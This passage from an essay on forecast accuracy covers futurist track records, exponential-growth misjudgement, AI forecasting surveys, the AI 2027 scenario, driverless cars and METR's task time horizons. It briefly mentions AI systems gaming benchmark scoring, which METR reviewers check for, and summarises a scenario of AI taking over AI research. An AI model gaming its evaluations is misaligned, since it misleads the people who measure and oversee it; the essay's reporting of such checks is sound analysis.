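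Luu's percentages make the comparison with the successful forecasters look stronger than it is. Luu admits choosing them from memory, which favours people who turned out to be right, and Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead. Yegge also described his method as writing down trends he had noticed while reading about the industry. Detailed knowledge did not guarantee accuracy, since Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Bill Gates, had equally good information but said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. So in Luu's review, people who knew what was driving a trend did better than people who only knew its shape, which is not quite the same as showing that forecasts from present capabilities beat extrapolation.

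The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in the review and reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who expect something dramatic, which is close to forecasting no change. This strategy works well, but as Luu says, a forecaster using it can't identify a big change until the change is already very likely.

### Kurzweil's scores, from 86% to 3%

Kurzweil's admirers quote an accuracy rate of 86%, or 127 of 147 predictions, including 12 that were "essentially correct". Luu graded a list that one of those admirers had cited in support of the claim, and only 4 of the 59 predictions he could score, or 7%, passed.

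Two sets of scores from volunteers fall in between. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book by Kurzweil into 172 statements, and nine volunteers each assessed at least some of them. A 2020 follow-up covered 105 statements about 2019, and the results were considerably worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% were rated true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil did particularly badly on virtual reality.

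Luu objects that these percentages count votes, not predictions, and that volunteers could skip statements. When he averaged the votes for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But averaging pulls every disputed statement towards the middle of the scale, and by the same method only 32 came out as "false", or 30% instead of 52%. The 3% therefore understates the share that came true. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that a charitable judge will call a vague prediction basically true and a less charitable one will not.

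According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil began studying technological trends because he had decided that technology firms usually fail through bad timing. His own predicted dates have changed a good deal. For example, in 2001 he expected life expectancy to start rising by a year every year by 2011. In 2016 he expected this by 2029, so the predicted date had moved back 18 years in 15 years.

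Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, read the evidence on futurists more favourably. He commissioned a scoring of predictions by three science-fiction writers, most of which were about developments 30 or more years ahead, and discussed the results on his blog, Cold Takes. Isaac Asimov got about half right, Arthur C. Clarke did about as well with less impressive predictions, and Robert Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky concluded that their record "looks ... fine", though he conceded that there is no clear benchmark for "fine".

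Luu mainly objects that Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of the calculation. If 30 predictions out of 100 are right, 40 are wrong and 30 are near misses, the score is 43% without the near misses and 30% if they count as wrong. Luu also found "correct" predictions that merely said something "may well" happen, which could hardly have been wrong. He is right on both points, but strict grading ignores how useful a near miss can be. A forecaster who described video calls in 1964 and got a detail wrong was more useful than one who said nothing, but strict grading gives both the same credit.

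### Fusion power

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, is the standard example of a technology whose predicted dates keep slipping. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000. The international reactor ITER, which seven partners agreed to build in 2006, was due to produce its first plasma in 2016, but its managers now expect research to start in 2034. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today, so a forecast made at any time from 1955 to 2006 that none would do so within twenty years would have been right.

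Trend extrapolation would have done badly for nuclear fusion, even with a good performance measure. Physicists measure progress by multiplying a plasma's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 this product doubled roughly every two years, and in 1996 a Japanese machine came within a factor of about two of what a self-sustaining reaction needs. Extending the trend would have predicted such a reaction before 2000. Instead, the record for machines that confine plasma with magnets stood for more than 25 years, because the next step required a far larger machine, such as ITER, which will cost more than €20 billion.

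Some forecasters of fusion power were less naive than the usual jokes about it imply. A 1976 US government plan gave dates for a demonstration plant ranging from 1990 to 2005, depending on the budget, and projected that at its lowest level of spending the plant would never be built. Actual budgets fell below that level. Kahn and Wiener put practical fusion on their list of less likely possibilities. In December 2022 a laser laboratory in California reached a milestone by getting 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion is famous because it is late, so as a single case it deserves no more weight than the first aeroplane does.

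### How people extend a rising curve

Kurzweil and the fusion planners expected too much growth, but people extending an exponential curve by eye in the laboratory nearly always expect too little. In the classic 1975 experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, participants saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and estimated its value five years later without calculating. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the estimates were below half the correct answer and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

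Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described the answers well. The follow-up paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* explains that when a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it as if the exponent were βbx, with β typically below 0.2. With b = 1 and β = 0.2, each step multiplies the index by 1.22 instead of 2.72. Someone who continued from 148 at that rate would reach about 400 after five years, less than 2% of the right answer. The follow-up found that a longer series did not help.

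*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of the participants who saw the falling series as numbers extended it correctly. A chart of the falling cost of sequencing a genome may therefore mislead people less than a chart of the rising number of genomes that can be sequenced for a million dollars, although both contain the same information.

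Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 research flawed and criticises scientists who cited it to explain the COVID-19 pandemic. But newer experiments have found the same bias, so the main result does not depend on the 1975 research. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people learned that a country had 974 infections and estimated the number 30 days later. One group received a daily growth rate and the other an equivalent doubling time. More than 110 people answered each question.

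| Growth | Correct answer | Median estimate, given the rate | Median estimate, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

Faster growth made the error much worse, and giving people a doubling time instead of a growth rate greatly reduced it. In the faster case, 90% of people showed the bias when given growth rates, and 67% did when given doubling times. In the slower case, the median estimate from a doubling time was slightly too high.

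People make the same mistake about growth they have lived through. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they followed something close to a straight line instead of a curve. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 46%.

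Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, where it forms a straight line, can reduce how much people underestimate it, but can also lead them to overestimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the pandemic. They underestimated the growth even though the news had made people highly aware of exponential growth, and they did so most on ordinary scales and when the epidemic was already advanced. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with a logarithmic scale overestimated the growth and had trouble reading values off the chart.

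These participants had no calculators, whereas the engineers and energy modellers in the earlier sections had computers and still made large errors in both directions. The experiments therefore explain a reader's initial disbelief at an exponential forecast better than they explain a professional's mistakes. They are still a reason to distrust the feeling that such a forecast must be absurd.

### When flattening a trend is right

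People sometimes flatten straight trends as well. Psychologists call this *trend damping* and usually explain it by *anchoring*, in which people start from a number in front of them, such as the average of the recent values, and adjust it too little. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, tested this on 1,620 people, who saw 48 months of average earnings at a company and predicted the next month's. In the rising version, earnings went from about £3,000 to £4,000 and averaged about £3,500. People who saw the whole series at once gave more weight to the average, while those who clicked through it month by month gave more weight to the latest value and predicted better.

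The bias is less consistent for straight lines than for exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, and their forecasts of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. Kusev and colleagues cite work by Harvey and Reimers in which people flattened steep trends but exaggerated shallow ones. This suggests that people expect trends to have a typical steepness and adjust their forecasts toward it, which is sensible because many steep curves in ordinary life turn out to be the start of an S-curve.

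It is also roughly what successful statistical methods do. A damped-trend forecast for h years ahead is

latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest yearly change,

where φ is a number slightly below 1. With φ = 0.8, the bracket is 3.6 after ten years, compared with 10 for a straight line, and it never exceeds 4. Methods of this kind have done well in the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the 1980s, in which entrants forecast hundreds or thousands of series whose later values the organisers have held back. One of the most accurate methods in the competition of 2000, which used 3,003 series, adds only half the slope of a straight line fitted to the past.

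Damping a trend makes forecasts more accurate for two reasons. First, a measured trend partly reflects luck, and the steepest trends in any collection have usually had the most luck, so on average they continue less steeply. Second, trends change, and growth in a product's sales or a firm's costs eventually slows or reverses. Both reasons apply strongly to the competitions, where most series come from business and economics and the forecasts look ahead between a few months and six years. They apply less to a technology that has improved quickly and steadily for decades.

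How much a forecast should damp the trend depends on the technology. The best damping factors in Farmer and Lafond's model were 0.88 for computer memory and 0.24 for aluminium. Wagenaar's participants in effect used a factor below 0.2, which would be close to the best available forecast for aluminium. At its average rate, the cost of memory falls 90-fold in ten years. A factor of 0.88 reduces that to 52-fold, and a factor of 0.2 reduces it to only about 2.5-fold.

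## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Organisers of recent AI forecasts have usually fixed the questions in advance and asked for probabilities, which makes these forecasts easier to score than Kurzweil's or Kahn's. Most cover no more than a few years. Forecasters generally expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, except for driverless cars.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

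| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts were poor, although the four results are not independent, since the same advances in language models raised all the scores. For MATH, even a crude extrapolation would have helped. The best published score was about 7% in 2021, and a Google model raised it to 50% while the tournament was under way. A straight line through those two points reaches 93% a year later. Models passed 90% in 2024, so the line was about a year early, but it was closer than a no-change forecast of 50%.

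The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount. Plants already captured nearly 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

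Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The two algorithms give similar answers to such questions, so the result is little help in judging which is better for a fast-moving technology. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that these pooled forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, and none that they beat the trend algorithm.

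The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction deserved more trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Short-run accuracy did not show which group to trust, because its correlations with participants' estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

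### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do dozens of tasks. The respondents were about right on translation. The median respondent expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which it could do by about 2023. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, was about 34 years, but it took nine. Respondents were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to be able to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022.

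Grace's team later asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. This 13-year shift suggests that the researchers had not been following a steady trend.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should not be so far apart. Forecasts that depend this heavily on wording are weak evidence about dates, whether they turn out to be too early or too late.

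### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where several measures of AI would stand a year later. According to the research group Epoch AI, 421 people took part. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually open to the idea of fast AI progress.

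The starting values in the table also serve as forecasts of no change. Some of these values rose when OpenAI announced its o3 model just after the survey opened, and the table shows the later values in brackets.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = expert solution) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
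| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than the no-change forecast on every row except public concern. On FrontierMath, its accuracy came partly from timing. Forecasts made before o3 were well below the outcome, and that one new data point was enough to move later forecasts somewhat above it.

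A few dozen respondents explained their answers. Epoch AI suggests that many based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the tasks looked rather than on the existing trend in scores. They also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny. The first reason is an argument from present capabilities, and it led to an underestimate of 20 percentage points.

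Respondents expected the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified to be near the test's practical ceiling of about 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. They also correctly predicted that companies would train their models for this kind of task, but scores fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling and thinks it may be chance. In any case, respondents were guessing where the curve would bend, which is rarely clear from early data.

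The largest error was in the forecast of *annualised* revenue, which is twelve times the latest month's revenue. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, and the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. But the starting value of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold. The out-of-date starting value and the underestimate of growth each made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.4. Energy modellers had also used out-of-date starting values in their forecasts of solar power.

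Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue. All the respondents were predicting the same seven outcomes, so these percentages are a weak test of calibration.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores have little to do with replacing workers, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts does not show who is right about the longer run.

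### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

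The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which experts, superforecasters and the public forecast METR's *task time horizon*. This measures how long the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate take people. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

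The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which roughly matched the long-run trend, but it started from a value that would soon be out of date. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the 3.4-hour figure is almost certainly too low.

Mathematics surprised the panel more. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Bazir reports that they gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. If the experts had spread their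 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given about a 5% chance of this happening by November 2026.

### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest task time horizon at 50% success, 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra started from the trend since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might recently have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

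Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra acknowledged that the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that could challenge the model. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

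METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, though the result is at her 80th percentile. Her March forecast is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Neither comparison is exact, because METR has added longer tasks to its test since January.

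Cotra's revised forecast was still far below an extrapolation of the newest data. Going from under 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling every 1.9 months, and ten more months at that rate would have given about 460 hours. Her long-run trend and her upward adjustment in January were more accurate than her reaction to one striking result.

Others had expected less than she did. In December 2025, traders in the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* put about a two-thirds chance on no model released by the end of August 2026 reaching a 12-hour horizon. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February 2026.

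Cotra made another kind of forecast in January, listing five things that AI probably still could not do by the end of 2026. She had no measured trend to extend, and judged from what the models at the time seemed unable to do. She expected to be right about four of the five. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By May, an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane.

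The Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend in AI models' own forecasting ability. Its ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters on the same questions, using the Brier score, where lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so if that rate held, the best model would match the superforecasters in 1.25 years, around late 2026. The institute's 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

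By July 2026 it had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If so, the extrapolation was only a few months late. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw, and adds that in the firm's own small sample of client work, AI models have not matched its superforecasters. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.)

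### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It contains many checkable predictions. An outside review in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged progress to be about a month behind the story.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, judged it more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated in February that measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. The estimate depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging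 over individual predictions gave 75%. In July they raised their overall estimate from 65% to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project has revised its expected dates as new evidence appeared. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts because AI had become better at programming faster than the project expected. The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

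Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, there will be AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of this before 2029.

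That is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which the same conversion turns into an AI-driven acceleration of between 1.2 and 2.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The new figure also measures something different from the grading, so AI's contribution to research can be ahead of the scenario even if benchmarks and revenue are behind it.

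In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that both the AI 2027 scenario and METR's trend greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He uses data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Comparing the same models at 80% success, he finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are over 100.

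Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own measurements. Critics have also objected that some requests inside companies may be impossible. If a fifth of all requests cannot succeed, no system can reach 80% success on work of any length. Even so, a gap of this size is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

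Most people have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own "continuation of trend" forecasts were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Progress they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

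Year-ahead predictions about the AI industry look less one-sided. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

### Driverless cars

A decade ago, company leaders were much further out about driverless cars.

| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla: "complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla began a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
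| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride services by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | In 2021 nearly every Lyft car still had a human driver |

These companies had products and shares to sell, but an independent forecaster who followed the best public trend could easily have agreed with them. California made companies report how often a human test driver had to take over. For Google's cars, the rate fell from 0.80 times per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016. If it had kept falling fourfold each year, it would have reached one takeover in about 1.3 million miles by 2020, whereas American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles. Instead, the rate was 0.18 in 2017, 0.09 in 2018 and 0.08 in 2019. Two data points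 had again given a poor estimate of the drift. Takeovers also differ from crashes, and companies could lower the count by testing on easier roads.

A calculation of the obstacles would have given a better forecast. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the chance of driving *n* million miles without a death is e^(−0.0109n), which falls to 5% when n is 275. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about two million miles by then.

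This is also why progress in chatbots was a poor guide to progress in self-driving cars, and vice versa. A program that fails at one coding task in five can still save time, because someone can check the result and try again, but a self-driving car has to handle rare situations correctly the first time.

Sceptics made mistakes too. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, most of them much more cautious than the industry's. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city to pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and by June 2024 anyone in San Francisco could use a Waymo service close to the one Brooks had described.

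Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Lyft alone gave about 16 million a week in 2024, so Zimmer's forecast is still far from coming true. Waymo had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, about the distance in the RAND calculation. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

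Waymo's growth is a second test of extrapolation. Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, a fivefold increase each year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 3 million a week, several times the actual number, while a no-change forecast of 250,000 would have been about half the actual number. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction.

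## Measured trends in AI capability and how far they can be extended

AI ability has no natural unit, unlike Waymo's service, which can be measured in rides. Every trend in AI ability therefore depends on a scale that somebody designed. METR's task time horizon rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. It is probably the AI measure most like the cost of sequencing a genome or the speed of an aircraft, and many forecasters have extended its trend.

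### How METR measures a task time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean averages logarithms, so one very slow attempt counts for less.) METR then runs the AI system on every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

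log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the task's length in minutes, p is the system's chance of success, α is higher for more capable systems, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% success the left side is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so β is about 0.57. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

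A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The system's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 systems. A system's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average success rate would imply.

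### A shorter and shorter doubling time

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In August, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

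In January 2026, METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1*, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Systems released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
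| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems from before 2023. The recent trend got steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the systems themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

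*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the revision, estimates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* gave a doubling time of four months and attributed it to the original chart, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

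### Running the March 2025 trend forward

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The table starts from that hour and doubles it every seven months.

| System and date | Trend forecast | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
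| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |
| Best public systems, November 2026 | 8 hours | about 40 hours | |

The first two estimates may be slightly too high, because METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. Correcting it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The last row again uses 40 hours for the working week that the best systems can now manage.

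After 21 months, the March 2025 trend, which doubled every seven months, was too low by a factor of about five, and a no-change forecast of one hour was too low by a factor of 40. Doubling every four months from the same one hour gives 37 hours. On the original tasks, the forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had both fallen inside METR's intervals, so for most of 2025 a forecaster had no strong reason to abandon the seven-month trend.

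A forecaster in January 2026 could choose among three trends in METR's revised figures. Extended from about five hours for Opus 4.5, the long-run trend gives 18 hours for November 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 34, and the trend since 2024 gives 83. The trend since 2023 came closest. Longer records generally gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests on cost data, but here the longest record gave about half the actual figure and the shortest about double.

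### Too few long tasks

Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when nobody completed a task, its creator or someone who knows the task well estimated its length.

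Medium-length tasks were scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six original tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and points out that a company could raise its system's horizon by training on such contests.

The human times have biases in both directions. Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, because the people who would have needed longest often give up. But METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, which makes tasks look longer.

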